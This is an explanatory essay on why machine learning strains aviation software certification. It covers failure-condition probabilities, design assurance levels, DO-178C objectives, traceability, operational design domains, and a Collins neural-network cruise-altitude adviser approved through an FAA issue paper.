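# Why machine learning challenges the tools and the paradigm of aviation safety

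## How aircraft software is approved today

An airliner relies on software to hold its course, manage its engines, show the pilots where they are and warn them when something is wrong. Before the aircraft can carry passengers, the manufacturer must supply evidence that the aircraft, including its software, meets the airworthiness rules, and a public authority must find that it does. This process is called certification. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union.

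Much of the evidence for approving aircraft software concerns how people wrote it: the initial requirements, the reviews and tests, and the records linking each step to the next. Aircraft makers now also want to use machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, avionics designers are looking first at complex algorithms and image processing. Such a program would have to pass an approval process that developed around ordinary software and begins with a rule about the whole aeroplane.

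### The rule for large aeroplanes

Section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations covers the equipment and systems of large ("transport category") aeroplanes. EASA's counterpart is CS 25.1309, part of its certification specifications for the same class of aircraft. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an FAA final rule that took effect on 26 September 2024, introduced the current American text and brought it closer to the European one. The remaining differences are mostly in wording and structure.

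The rule requires equipment to perform as intended in the aeroplane's operating conditions if the aeroplane needs it for certification or if its improper functioning would reduce safety. The applicant (the company seeking approval) must also show that the worse a failure's consequences, the more rarely it will happen.

That second demand concerns failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aeroplane, the people aboard or other persons, to which one or more failures or errors contribute. For example, a broken height sensor is a failure, and a wrong height on the crew's display as they come in to land is a failure condition. Its severity depends on the phase of flight, the weather and other circumstances. There are five classes of severity, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any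 single failure. A hazardous one must be "extremely remote" and a major one "remote".

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular that accompanies the rule, gives a number for each of these terms. The table shows the upper limit for each class and the design assurance level (DAL) that normally goes with it. The DAL is a grade of rigour for the development work.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of | DAL |
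|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to do its tasks reliably, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, significant extra workload, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
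| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra workload, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | No requirement | E |

The average probability per flight hour is the number of times engineers expect the failure condition to occur during the operating life of all aeroplanes of the type, divided by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. That makes 90,000 hours for each aircraft and 90 million for the fleet. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, a major failure condition would occur a little less than once in the life of each aircraft. At 10⁻⁷, a hazardous one would occur about nine times in the life of the fleet. At 10⁻⁹, the expected number of catastrophic events in the fleet is 0.09, so most likely there would never be one. This matches the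 rule's verbal definition of an extremely improbable failure condition as one that is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of the type.

The FAA introduced the numerical targets in 1982, when aeroplanes were gaining more functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and it still treats them as a supplement to engineering judgement. Meeting them is some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. For minor failure conditions, the applicant need not calculate anything. No calculation overrides the older principle of fail-safe design, which requires the designer to assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to ensure that the result is not a catastrophe.

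### From severity to rigour

Engineers can give a valve or a switch a figure such as 10⁻⁵ because they can measure how often it breaks. The authorities assign no such figure to a mistake in a program and instead rely on the rigour of the development work. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing and direct inspection can still find the mistakes in a simple system. In a highly integrated system, engineers may be unable to determine all the possible states, or there may be far too many to test. For these systems, applicants use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work meant to show, with adequate confidence, that errors in the requirements, design and implementation have been found and corrected.

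The DAL determines how much of this work the applicant must do. It depends on the severity of the worst effect a function's failure could have and on any protection the system's architecture offers, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales and other, mostly French, organisations. Engineers then use this level to assign one to each piece of software or hardware that helps perform the function, called its item development assurance level (IDAL).

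Four industry standards contain the detail. They come from SAE International, RTCA and the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE), where manufacturers, suppliers and authorities meet. As Durand, Dubois and Moss explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), these standards have no legal force. They matter because the authorities recognise them as means of compliance, or methods for showing that an aircraft meets a regulation. A manufacturer may propose another method and try to persuade the authority to accept it.

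ARP4754B, from SAE, covers the development of the whole aircraft and its systems. Engineers list what the aircraft must do, allocate each function to a system, write the requirements, check that they are the right ones, build the system and verify it. LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing v2.1*, a guide from a supplier of software testing tools, puts the hazard analysis before system development because the analysis supplies the DALs that engineers then allocate to hardware and software.

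ARP4761A, the companion volume on safety assessment, also from SAE, supplies the methods for that analysis. The process begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which a team classifies the effects of each function being lost or going wrong. A preliminary system safety assessment then evaluates the proposed design against the safety requirements, using techniques such as fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis. Once the system exists, a final system safety assessment checks it against the same requirements. Engineers draw this sequence as a V, with designs evaluated down the left side, from the aircraft to its parts, and the finished product evaluated up the right side, from the parts to the aircraft.

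RTCA published DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, in December 2011, and EUROCAE issues the same text as ED-12C. Holloway points out in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA paper on the standard, that its predecessor, DO-178B of 1992, had by then been the main route to approval for software on commercial aeroplanes for about two decades. DO-178C consists largely of objectives, which are things that must be true of the software and its records, along with activities for reaching them. Annex A sorts the objectives into ten tables, which cover areas such as planning, development, verification, configuration management (the control of versions), quality assurance and liaison with the authority.

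For example, the table on checking the software's high-level requirements has seven objectives, which *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reproduces from a working project. The requirements must comply with the system requirements and be traceable to them. They must also be accurate and consistent, verifiable, compatible with the target computer, and in line with the project's own writing standards. The algorithms must be accurate.

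The number of objectives increases with the level, from 26 at Level D to 62 at Level C, 69 at Level B and 71 at Level A, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives the same counts and lists none for Level E. The largest increase is from D to C, which adds most of the checks on detailed design and source code. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but higher levels also require people independent of the developers to do more of the checking. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant who uses the standard should satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

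DO-254 is the electronic hardware counterpart to DO-178C, the software standard. It matters most for custom and programmable chips, whose logic can be as complex as software and contain the same kinds of design mistakes.

### A landing-gear warning, from hazard to approval

In a fictional example, a manufacturer developing an airliner wants a warning to sound if the aircraft comes in to land with its wheels up.

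In the functional hazard assessment, pilots and safety engineers consider two ways the warning could fail. It could sound when the wheels are safely down, which they class as minor because it would distract the crew and perhaps cause them to abandon a good approach. It could also stay silent when the wheels are up. The crew would still have the landing checklist and the three green lights that show each leg is locked, so silence alone would not cause an accident, but the team classes it as major because it would remove a significant safety margin. The more severe classification applies, so the function is Level C, and an unnoticed loss of the warning must be no more frequent than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

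The first design does not pass because it relies on one radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground. The supplier's records show that this device gives a wrong height without any sign of trouble about 5 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. The engineers add a second altimeter and have the computer compare the two. If the heights disagree, the crew see a message that the gear warning is out of order and know to check the wheels themselves. The warning can now be lost unnoticed from this cause only if both altimeters go wrong in the same way at once. The engineers therefore also look for anything that could make that happen, such as a shared power supply, in a check called common mode analysis.

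The team then writes the requirements. *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) sets out the fixed chain of development steps in DO-178: high-level requirements, then low-level requirements and a software architecture, then source code, then an executable program on the target hardware. The high-level requirement for the warning reads: "When the aircraft is descending below 800 feet above the ground and any landing-gear leg is not locked down, the warning shall sound within one second." Before building on this requirement, the team has to validate it, which means checking that it specifies the right behavior. Pilots fly approaches in a simulator and confirm that a warning at 800 feet leaves time to break off the landing.

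A software engineer then breaks the sentence into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further information. Every tenth of a second the program must read both altimeters, the rate of descent and the three lock switches. The dangerous combination must persist for five readings in a row before the warning sounds, so that a momentary flicker in a switch does not set it off. Five readings take half a second, which fits within the one second that the high-level requirement allows. At the centre of the source code is a line much like this one:

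`unsafe = descending && (height_ft < 800) && !all_legs_locked;`

The company's database links the hazard to the system requirement, the system requirement to the high-level requirement, and so on down to that line of code. These links, which also run in the other direction, provide traceability. According to Durand and colleagues, traceability is used under DO-178C to show that the code fulfils every requirement and that the program contains no code without a corresponding requirement. If the pilots later ask for 1,000 feet instead of 800, the engineers can also use the links to find which requirements, lines and tests they have to revisit.

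Testers write their tests from the requirements, not the code. They check that the warning sounds at 799 feet and stays silent at 800 when one leg is unlocked and the aircraft is descending, that it stays silent at any height when all three legs are locked, and that the out-of-order message appears when the altimeters disagree. A tool records which parts of the program the tests exercise. Level C requires the tests to reach every statement, while Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, a much stricter measure. Someone other than the programmer reviews the code against the low-level requirements. Meanwhile, the hardware team takes the programmable chip that reads the lock switches through DO-254, and a laboratory subjects the finished box to heat, vibration and electrical interference under another standard, DO-160.

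*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes three roles in a DO-178C approval. The developers produce the evidence. Evaluators accredited by the authority, called designated engineering representatives in the United States, examine it at four stages during development. The authority oversees the evaluators. For the landing-gear warning, an evaluator would read the plans before much code exists, sample the trace links, look at how the team dealt with failed tests, and review the final record of what the team did and which problems remain open.

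The system safety assessment comes last and returns to the failure condition the process started from. It combines the calculated rate of hardware failures, the common mode analysis and the evidence that the software team met the 62 objectives for Level C. If the authority accepts this, the warning becomes part of the aircraft's approved design. The approval covers the software as installed in that aircraft, for that function, with that hazard classification.

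### What a trained neural network is

No programmer writes a line like the one above for a neural network. A neural network is a large formula made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the units in the next layer. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the w's are its weights, b is one more adjustable number and f is the fixed function. The arithmetic is simple, but Durand and colleagues note that such models often contain millions of these adjustable numbers, or parameters.

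People choose the layout of the network. The values of the weights come from training. In supervised learning, the form on which most work in aviation concentrates, engineers collect a set of examples, each an input with the right answer attached, for instance camera images with a label that says whether a runway is in view. If x is an input, u its correct answer, and θ stands for all the parameters together, the network computes an answer h_θ(x). A loss function measures how far the answers are from the correct ones, on average over the n training examples:

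L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ)

Training searches for parameters that make the loss small. The computer works out whether a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. As a formula, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the set of slopes and η is the step size.

A network with one weight can show how training works. Let the network be h = wx, with the single example x = 2 and correct answer u = 1, and let w start at 0.3. The output is 0.6, and the squared error is 0.16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (0.6 − 1) × 2 = −1.6. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 0.46, the output rises to 0.92, and the error falls to 0.0064. Real training adjusts all the weights at once and repeats this over many complete passes through the data, called epochs. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler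 and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure step by step.

A network with low error on its training examples may still do poorly on others, because it may have memorised the examples. Engineers therefore divide their data into three parts. The training set determines the weights, and the validation set guides choices such as the number of layers and when to stop training. Engineers use the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the network generalises to inputs it was not trained on. For aircraft, Durand and colleagues propose that a separate quality or certification team should hold the test set and never show it to the developers.

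After training a network, engineers can freeze its weights and install it on the aircraft, where it only evaluates its formula. The networks that Durand and colleagues consider are deterministic, so the same image always produces the same answer. Weights can also keep changing in service as new data arrives. The FAA distinguishes between learned AI, which is static in operation, and learning AI, which continues to adapt on the aircraft. The developer trains learned AI beforehand, and the safety work takes place before it flies. Any retrained version has to go through that work again before release. With learning AI, nobody can check each version in advance, so the safety case has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards learning AI as a matter for research.

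Most of the aviation literature considers only learned AI for the same reason. Delseny and colleagues limit themselves to supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, which they call a reasonable first step towards certification. The FAA and EASA are working out how to approve such models. SAE committee G-34 and EUROCAE working group WG-114 are jointly drafting an industry standard for machine learning in aviation, which the authorities could recognise as they did DO-178C.

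## Two different claims: the tools fail, or the paradigm fails

SAE and EUROCAE are writing a new standard because DO-178C and its companions do not fit trained models well. Some methods in these standards may not produce useful evidence when engineers apply them to a neural network, in which case the industry needs better methods. It is also possible that the reasoning from that evidence to an approval no longer holds. Better methods of the same kind would not help then.

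A tool is a method for producing safety evidence, such as requirements tracing, structural coverage or a fault tree. A paradigm is the set of premises that explains why that evidence justifies approving an aircraft. Machine learning could invalidate some of the tools, the paradigm, or both.

### The tool claim

The claim that the tools fail is an argument in three steps:

1. A tool produces evidence about a design only if the design has certain features.
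2. A trained model lacks those features.
3. The tool's result for a trained model is therefore empty or misleading.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. In an ordinary program, different parts run under different conditions. If the tests of the landing-gear warning never make the two altimeters disagree, the code for the out-of-order message never runs. The coverage report shows the gap, so the testers know that a test or a requirement is missing. A neural network has no such separate parts. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. A bad network reaches that figure as easily as a good one, so it would mislead a reviewer who took it for a sign of thorough testing.

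The claim that the tools fail has to be argued for one tool and one kind of design at a time. A defender can reply that a particular model has the feature the tool needs, or that the tool needs less than its critics suppose. Some tools are also still useful for part of the work. The FAA treats a trained model as a mathematical function, which engineers then implement in software and hardware, and it calls the implementation "entirely traditional". Engineers can trace the code to the definition of the function and test that it does the arithmetic correctly, but they cannot trace the function's weights to the higher-level requirements.

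### The paradigm claim

The claim that the paradigm fails needs more support:

1. Approval rests on general premises about how people design and operate aircraft.
2. Machine learning makes at least one of these premises false.
3. No substitute tool restores it.
4. An applicant could therefore supply all the customary evidence, and the authority would still lack a good reason to approve the aircraft.

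The third step is the hardest to establish, because it covers methods that nobody has invented yet. The lack of a method today does not prove it. *AFE 87* (2020) concludes that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, but it limits the conclusion to "today's level of technology and industrial practice" and calls for more research. The report comes from the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative at Texas A&M University, and the project team included engineers from Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA. Its wording leaves open the possibility that a future tool could work. A stronger claim needs a reason why no tool could, for instance that it would have nothing independent to check the model against.

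The paradigm can also fail while the tools appear to work. Engineers often run the same program on several independent computers so that the function survives if one breaks. As AVSI explains, this mainly protects against hardware failure, and it relies on the belief that the development process has already made the software good enough. If two computers run the same neural network, an engineer can still draw a fault tree with two independent branches and calculate a very small probability that both fail. That calculation is correct for hardware failures, but it is a poor measure of the overall risk because both copies will misread any image that one of them misreads.

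### A test that separates them

To decide which claim a difficulty supports, it helps to ask whether another method could serve the same purpose without changing the structure of the safety argument. If it could, only a tool has failed, but if the argument itself has to change, the difficulty challenges the paradigm.

The shape of the argument means the statements it consists of and how they support one another. For the landing-gear warning, the argument is roughly that the requirements describe the right behaviour, the program does what they describe and nothing else, and the hardware breaks rarely enough. If all three are true, the failure condition is as rare as its severity requires.

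Suppose the manufacturer replaces the three lock switches with a camera and a neural network that judges from the picture whether each leg is locked. The testers would learn almost nothing from statement coverage, since the first picture may run all the code that multiplies and adds. They might instead build a set of pictures that systematically varies the light, the weather, the dirt on the lens and the position of the legs. If tests on these pictures could show that the network meets its requirements and has no unintended behaviour, they would replace coverage, and every statement in the argument would still be true.

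But perhaps the best achievable result is a network that mistakes an unlocked landing gear leg for a locked one in one picture out of 10,000. The team then has to claim that the program is wrong at a known rate, because it can no longer claim that the program does what the requirements describe. It has to enter that rate in the safety assessment next to the failure rate of the altimeters. The aircraft might still be safe enough, but the team would have to argue for its safety in a different way.

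Whether machine learning breaks only the tools or also the paradigm depends on how one describes a tool's purpose. A workable description names the statement that the tool supports. It is too narrow to say that tracing exists to link each line of code to a requirement, because only tracing can do that, and every broken tool would then look like a broken paradigm. Saying that it exists to make people confident in the aircraft is too broad, since almost anything could serve that purpose and no paradigm would ever break. According to AVSI, requirements-based verification and a transparent design structure together support two statements: the item implements its intended functions correctly, and it implements only those functions. A replacement has to support the same two statements.

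In their white paper, Delseny and colleagues use a related check, looking for conventional techniques in certified systems that raise difficulties similar to those of machine learning. Where they find one, the existing process has already coped with such a difficulty, which weakens the case that machine learning requires a new paradigm on that point.

### Five premises of the present process

No standard lists the premises of aviation approval in one place. The approval process for the landing-gear warning relied heavily on five of them, and machine learning challenges each one to some degree.

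(A) People can state the intended behaviour well enough to check the design against it. The requirement for the landing-gear warning is one sentence long, and a tester can tell from it that silence at 799 feet is an error. For a trained model, examples replace much of the written requirement. AVSI, citing work on driver assistance in cars, asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. If the examples are the only statement of what the model should do, engineers have no independent standard for judging whether the examples are wrong.

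Engineers can assign hazards to components whose failures they can list and keep independent. A failure modes and effects analysis starts from a list of the ways a part can fail. The FAA warns that engineers may not have identified a trained model's anomalous behaviour, and may not even be able to.

(C) Aviation controls design errors through rigorous development and does not measure them as probabilities. AVSI states the underlying assumption that the work required by the assigned IDAL gives enough confidence that a software design error will not contribute to a hazard. Machine-learning engineers, however, usually describe their models by error rates. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft standard, equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some error.

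(D) The approved design stays fixed until the authority approves it again. A frozen network satisfies this premise as well as any other program. AVSI recommends keeping to the premise even when developers retrain a model on in-service data. For a system that continues to learn on the aircraft, the FAA thinks new regulations may be necessary, for example to require active monitoring or recurrent certification.

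(E) A pilot or an independent system catches what remains, and a named designer is accountable for the design. The FAA wants pilots to understand the modes and malfunctions of their automation, and it rejects the idea that an AI system can be accountable. When automation takes over a task, responsibility moves from the operator to the designer, who may be unable to explain how a trained model produces its outputs. AVSI finds it unclear how an automatic monitor could detect in flight that a network has misclassified an image, although it could check that the aircraft keeps a safe distance from obstacles.

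These premises depend on one another. A rigorous process finds errors by comparing the design with its requirements, so it is much less effective if nobody can write adequate requirements. Redundant computers protect a function only if the program they share is sound, so doubts about the development process also weaken the claim that the computers fail independently. AVSI describes the overall effect as a redistribution of confidence, in which engineers have to establish elsewhere in the system what they can no longer establish about the single item. The dispute is often about whether they can do so.

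### Earlier changes in aviation

Aviation has absorbed new ways of making software before. RTCA published DO-178C together with supplements for particular techniques. One of them, DO-331, covers model-based development, in which engineers express requirements or a design as a model, such as a block diagram. They may generate the code from the model automatically, and can do part of the verification by simulating the model. Another, DO-333, covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program has a stated property. It lets proof replace some of the reviews and tests.

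By the test above, both supplements changed the tools but kept the paradigm. People still write down the intended behaviour, whether in sentences, diagrams or logic, and the evidence still has to show that the program does what was intended and nothing else. An evaluator who knew only the older methods would have to learn new techniques but would recognise the argument.

The arrival of software is a harder case. For mechanical and electrical parts, engineers can combine measured failure rates: two independent pumps that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But a program does not wear out, so if it produces a wrong output, the mistake was there from the beginning and is in every copy. Accepting rigorous development in place of a failure rate made part of the safety argument depend on how people had done their work, which added the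 premise about process rigour to the paradigm.

The history of aircraft software offers an argument against calling this a change of paradigm. The FAA points out that the same kind of performance-based regulation, which states what a system must achieve and not how to build it, was already in use when software first became part of aircraft designs. On this view, the authorities kept the rules and accepted new means of compliance. Both accounts can be true. A regulation about intended function and acceptable risk does not explain why particular evidence is convincing, so the reasons for believing that an aircraft complies can change while the regulation stays the same.

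The precedent also shows that a new premise needs support from experience. AVSI considers the purely qualitative treatment of software arguably justified because the established techniques have proved very effective at limiting design errors. Trained models have no comparable record in certified aircraft, so their developers cannot yet make the same argument.

### Where the authorities and the industry stand

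The FAA asks what is unique to machine learning that existing regulations and guidance cannot address, and whether it should modify them, write new ones, or use special conditions, which are requirements written for a design with novel features. It expects the present performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned AI, which developers freeze before use. But it finds the existing guidance for software and complex hardware inadequate, because training produces an implementation that nobody designed and so breaks the chain of requirements.

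The FAA's position is closest to the tool claim, since most of the remedies it proposes are tools: suitable formal methods, new testing tools, and extensive stress testing of the model, the system and the aircraft. But the FAA also observes that conventional assurance rests on the premise that a designer can explain every aspect of the design, and that such explanations do not readily extend to AI. Its confidence in the regulations does not settle the matter, because the regulations could remain while the premises change, as arguably happened with software. That confidence is also an expectation, which the FAA intends to try out on less critical functions before moving to more critical ones.

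AVSI goes further in its diagnosis but proposes a more conservative remedy. Its engineers find that machine learning removes the foundation of the current paradigm "at the item level", meaning the individual piece of software or hardware, because datasets replace written requirements and the usual tools no longer give a full understanding of the design's structure. They call the present guidance "necessary but insufficient", want trained models to meet its intent, and ask for additions to it. One option they raise is to surround the model with conventionally built monitors and backups. In effect, they accept that a premise fails inside the item and hope to contain the damage at the system level. The report draws on a literature search and specialists' judgement, not on a trial certification. It is good evidence of what manufacturers and regulators found lacking in 2020, but weaker evidence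 of what later methods could supply.

A year later, a joint SAE and EUROCAE committee reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021). The committee assessed whether the software, hardware and system standards were compatible with how engineers typically develop machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, report that both this document and the AVSI study found traditional development assurance insufficient on its own, and that the FAA and EASA have endorsed the concerns in both.

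There is more agreement that a gap exists than about how deep it is. The SAE International and EUROCAE presentation contrasts knowledge-based engineering, in which people design things that other people can understand and audit, with data-driven engineering, in which a machine produces the low-level design. The committee intends its new standard, built around learning assurance (development assurance extended to data and training), to fill the gap without changing the standards for whole systems, even though this contrast sounds like a change of paradigm. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise write of a "paradigm shift" but describe system-level safety assessment as largely unchanged. Keeping the system-level process works only if that process can use what the new standard provides. System assessment has always treated software as free of serious design errors, so it may have to change if the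 software comes with an error rate.

Delseny and colleagues raise the problem closest to the paradigm claim. They write that the existing standards may not fully apply to systems with machine learning and that, even where they do, following them may miss the intent of certification. An applicant could then complete every objective without showing what the objectives were meant to show. The network that reached 100% coverage with one test is a small example. A better measure would fix the problem if it were limited to coverage, but if it occurred across the standard, completing the process would no longer be a reason to trust the product.

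They respond by asking which properties a system should have for an authority to certify it. They name eight, including robustness, explainability and specifiability (how completely a list of requirements can describe the system). An applicant could demonstrate these properties within a prescribed process, as today, or an authority could certify a product because it has the right properties, whatever process produced it. The second approach would rely less on process rigour, but someone would have to prove that the chosen properties cover everything certification is meant to ensure. Delseny and colleagues found no consensus on such a set. AVSI adds that demonstrating the properties would be no easier than meeting the present objectives, and that the industry has no accepted method for showing how much confidence an argument based on them deserves.

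## Requirements and traceability

Premise (A) is that people can state the intended behaviour of a design well enough to check the design against it. In aviation, they state it in requirements and use traceability to link the requirements for the whole aircraft down to single lines of code.

The links show that the developers have built everything the requirements describe and nothing else. A link counts as evidence only because a reviewer can read the items at both ends and judge whether the lower one implements its part of the upper one. The FAA describes engineers validating each level against the one above it "through rational explanation and traceability". For the landing-gear warning, a reviewer can confirm that the rule requiring five readings in a row still meets the one-second limit.

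Sometimes the lower level contains a requirement that the upper one does not, such as the five-reading rule. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement. The developers must write down why they added it and report it to the people doing the safety assessment, who consider whether it creates a new hazard.

### Where the chain breaks

If a camera system has the requirement "The system shall detect the runway from three nautical miles away," a programmer writing ordinary code would have to break it into smaller statements. A runway is a long, pale strip with parallel edges, but so is a motorway, and a wet runway may be dark. It has painted markings at each end, but at some airports they have worn away. Each statement needs exceptions, and those exceptions need their own. With machine learning, engineers avoid this work by training a network on labelled pictures, which produces weights without anyone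 writing the list of statements.

A very small network shows why nobody can recover the list from the weights. The one-weight network described earlier, h = wx, was learning to output 1 for the input 2. With more training, its weight would settle at 0.5. That weight is traceable because it fulfils the requirement "the output shall be half the input" and any other value would violate it.

Two such units in a row compute h = w₂w₁x, and the network is correct whenever w₁w₂ = 0.5. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this, including 1 and 0.5 or 0.25 and 2, and the pair that training finds depends on the starting values. A reviewer who sees that w₁ is 0.25 cannot tell whether it is right without also checking w₂, because the requirement applies only to the product of the weights. In a large network, whether a weight is right depends on a great many others.

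According to the FAA, engineers can still derive system requirements from aircraft requirements, and item requirements from system requirements, but they cannot derive lower-level requirements that describe the network. They therefore cannot show that such requirements cover the item requirements. The FAA concludes that the learned model takes the place of the lower-level requirements. The model gives a programmer the exact computations to implement but does not show a reviewer the reasons for them. SAE International and EUROCAE likewise note that engineers cannot trace such a machine-made design directly to functional needs.

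Tracing is meant to find requirements that the software does not implement and code that no requirement calls for. Machine learning undermines both uses. Nobody can identify the weights that detect a runway at dusk, so the trace records will not show a gap if the network lacks that ability. It is also impossible to pick out weights that serve no requirement, so tracing will not reveal if the network has learned to rely on the mown grass beside the runways in its training pictures.

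### Substitutes for the missing links

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, by Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) at the autonomous flight company Xwing, lists five things that determine a model's output: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the model and the input image. If training and operation are both deterministic, nothing else affects the output. The first four are fixed before the aircraft takes off, so engineers can keep records of them. Most proposals for replacing traceability move the links from the weights to what produced the weights.

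One proposal treats the data as requirements. A picture labelled "runway" then becomes a very small requirement that the model shall answer "runway" for that picture. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has described to industry six characteristics for which applicants will have to write requirements, and two of them depend on this idea. The first is precision, which is how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output specified in the data. The second is data completeness, which means that the data cover the whole range of valid inputs, so as to define the intended behaviour. The other four are the model's behaviour inside and outside its operational design domain (ODD), its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

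Data requirements partly serve the first purpose, since a tester can check whether the model gives the specified answer for each example. But a written requirement also covers cases that nobody has considered individually. "Below 800 feet" applies to 799 feet and 412 feet, whereas a labelled picture specifies the answer only for that picture. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all are meaningless noise, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to list. The examples therefore provide little evidence that the model does nothing unintended on other inputs.

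A wrong label in the training set is also a wrong requirement, and training pushes the model towards meeting it. AVSI asked how to determine that a training set is correct and complete, and rejected using one as a substitute for a specification.

An explicit ODD brings back some written requirements. For a camera that looks for other aircraft, Gariel and colleagues would define the domain by location, weather, time of day, traffic level, attributes of the other aircraft and characteristics of the camera. They want the applicant to list every external condition the system may encounter and the proportion in which each will occur. Engineers can then set performance limits for particular conditions, such as a maximum rate of missed aircraft at close range in good visibility, and a looser limit for rare and less dangerous situations.

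Engineers can also require the model to locate the other aircraft accurately in the picture. The usual measure is intersection over union. The model draws a box around the aircraft, and engineers divide the area where it overlaps the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 10 pixels square and one lies 2 pixels to the side of the other, the result is 80/120, or about 0.67.

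People can write these requirements before training begins, so the ODD restores much of the first purpose. Engineers can link "works at dusk" to a set of dusk pictures and to the model's results on them. But six conditions with five possible values each already make 15,625 combinations, and the team has no evidence that the model works in a combination for which it has no pictures.

The ODD does less for the second purpose, and it changes the meaning of "unintended". In ordinary software, an unintended function is one that no requirement describes, but in the FAA's list of characteristics, unintended behaviour is the model's output for an input outside the ODD. This gives engineers a boundary to monitor, but a strange response inside it becomes an error to measure rather than a function to find and remove. Engineers may also struggle to tell whether a condition that nobody thought to list,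 such as a new type of runway light, is inside the ODD.

Gariel and colleagues add a system of records that links requirements to versions of the data, the code and the trained model. The team keeps the source and labels of each image and can reconstruct every data set. It also sets aside a data set for certification. Ideally, an independent party should collect this data, but it must at least come from separate flights. EASA's guidance calls for similar records, from the raw data to the installed model. If a crew reports that the system missed a snow-covered runway, the engineers can look up how many pictures of snow went into that version.

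Like the old links, such records help with investigations and changes. They also show that the model on the aircraft is the one the team tested. They serve the two main purposes less well because they document what caused a weight without justifying it. Tracing a line of code to a requirement shows why the line should be there, but tracing a weight to 40,000 pictures shows only how the weight came about, and a harmful weight could be traced in the same way.

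According to Gariel and colleagues, acceptable performance on the certification data must imply acceptable performance throughout the operational domain. This is a statistical inference from a sample. It may be a good one, but a reviewer cannot follow it step by step from the requirement to the design.

### The cruise-altitude adviser

Collins Aerospace, an American avionics manufacturer, has worked through these questions with the FAA on a real product. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilots. This altitude changes during a flight because the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel and because winds vary with altitude. The conventional algorithm needs a lot of computation, so Collins uses a compact neural network instead.

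Bezzecchi and colleagues, who include Darren Cofer of Collins, described the project at the European Rotorcraft Forum in September 2025. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a low-criticality function. It is at Level D because the network only makes recommendations, and a pilot decides whether to follow them. "We started small," a speaker named Ford said of the company's approach, as quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*.

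The FAA has no general guidance for approving trained models, so Collins used the issue paper process. In an issue paper, the FAA and an applicant record a certification question that the existing guidance does not settle, along with the answer they agree on. Collins first submitted a white paper about the network, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise under three headings:

- The design and intended use of the network, including its architecture and its ODD.
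- The training data and process, including how Collins collected and curated the data sets, which tools it used and which training parameters it chose.
- The test results, as evidence that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for the advisory function.

Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness regulations, and the FAA approved the resulting issue paper under special project number SP06883WI-Q. The agreed means of compliance applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. Collins was not allowed to provide less assurance for the network on the grounds that it was only one component of a larger program.

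Bezzecchi and colleagues do not give the number of weights, the size of the data sets or the measured accuracy. Their account is good evidence of the kinds of material the FAA will consider at Level D, but it gives little idea of how much is enough. They conclude that applicants can certify new machine-learning algorithms under existing processes if they supply robust data and analysis, but this function had an advantage that many others lack.

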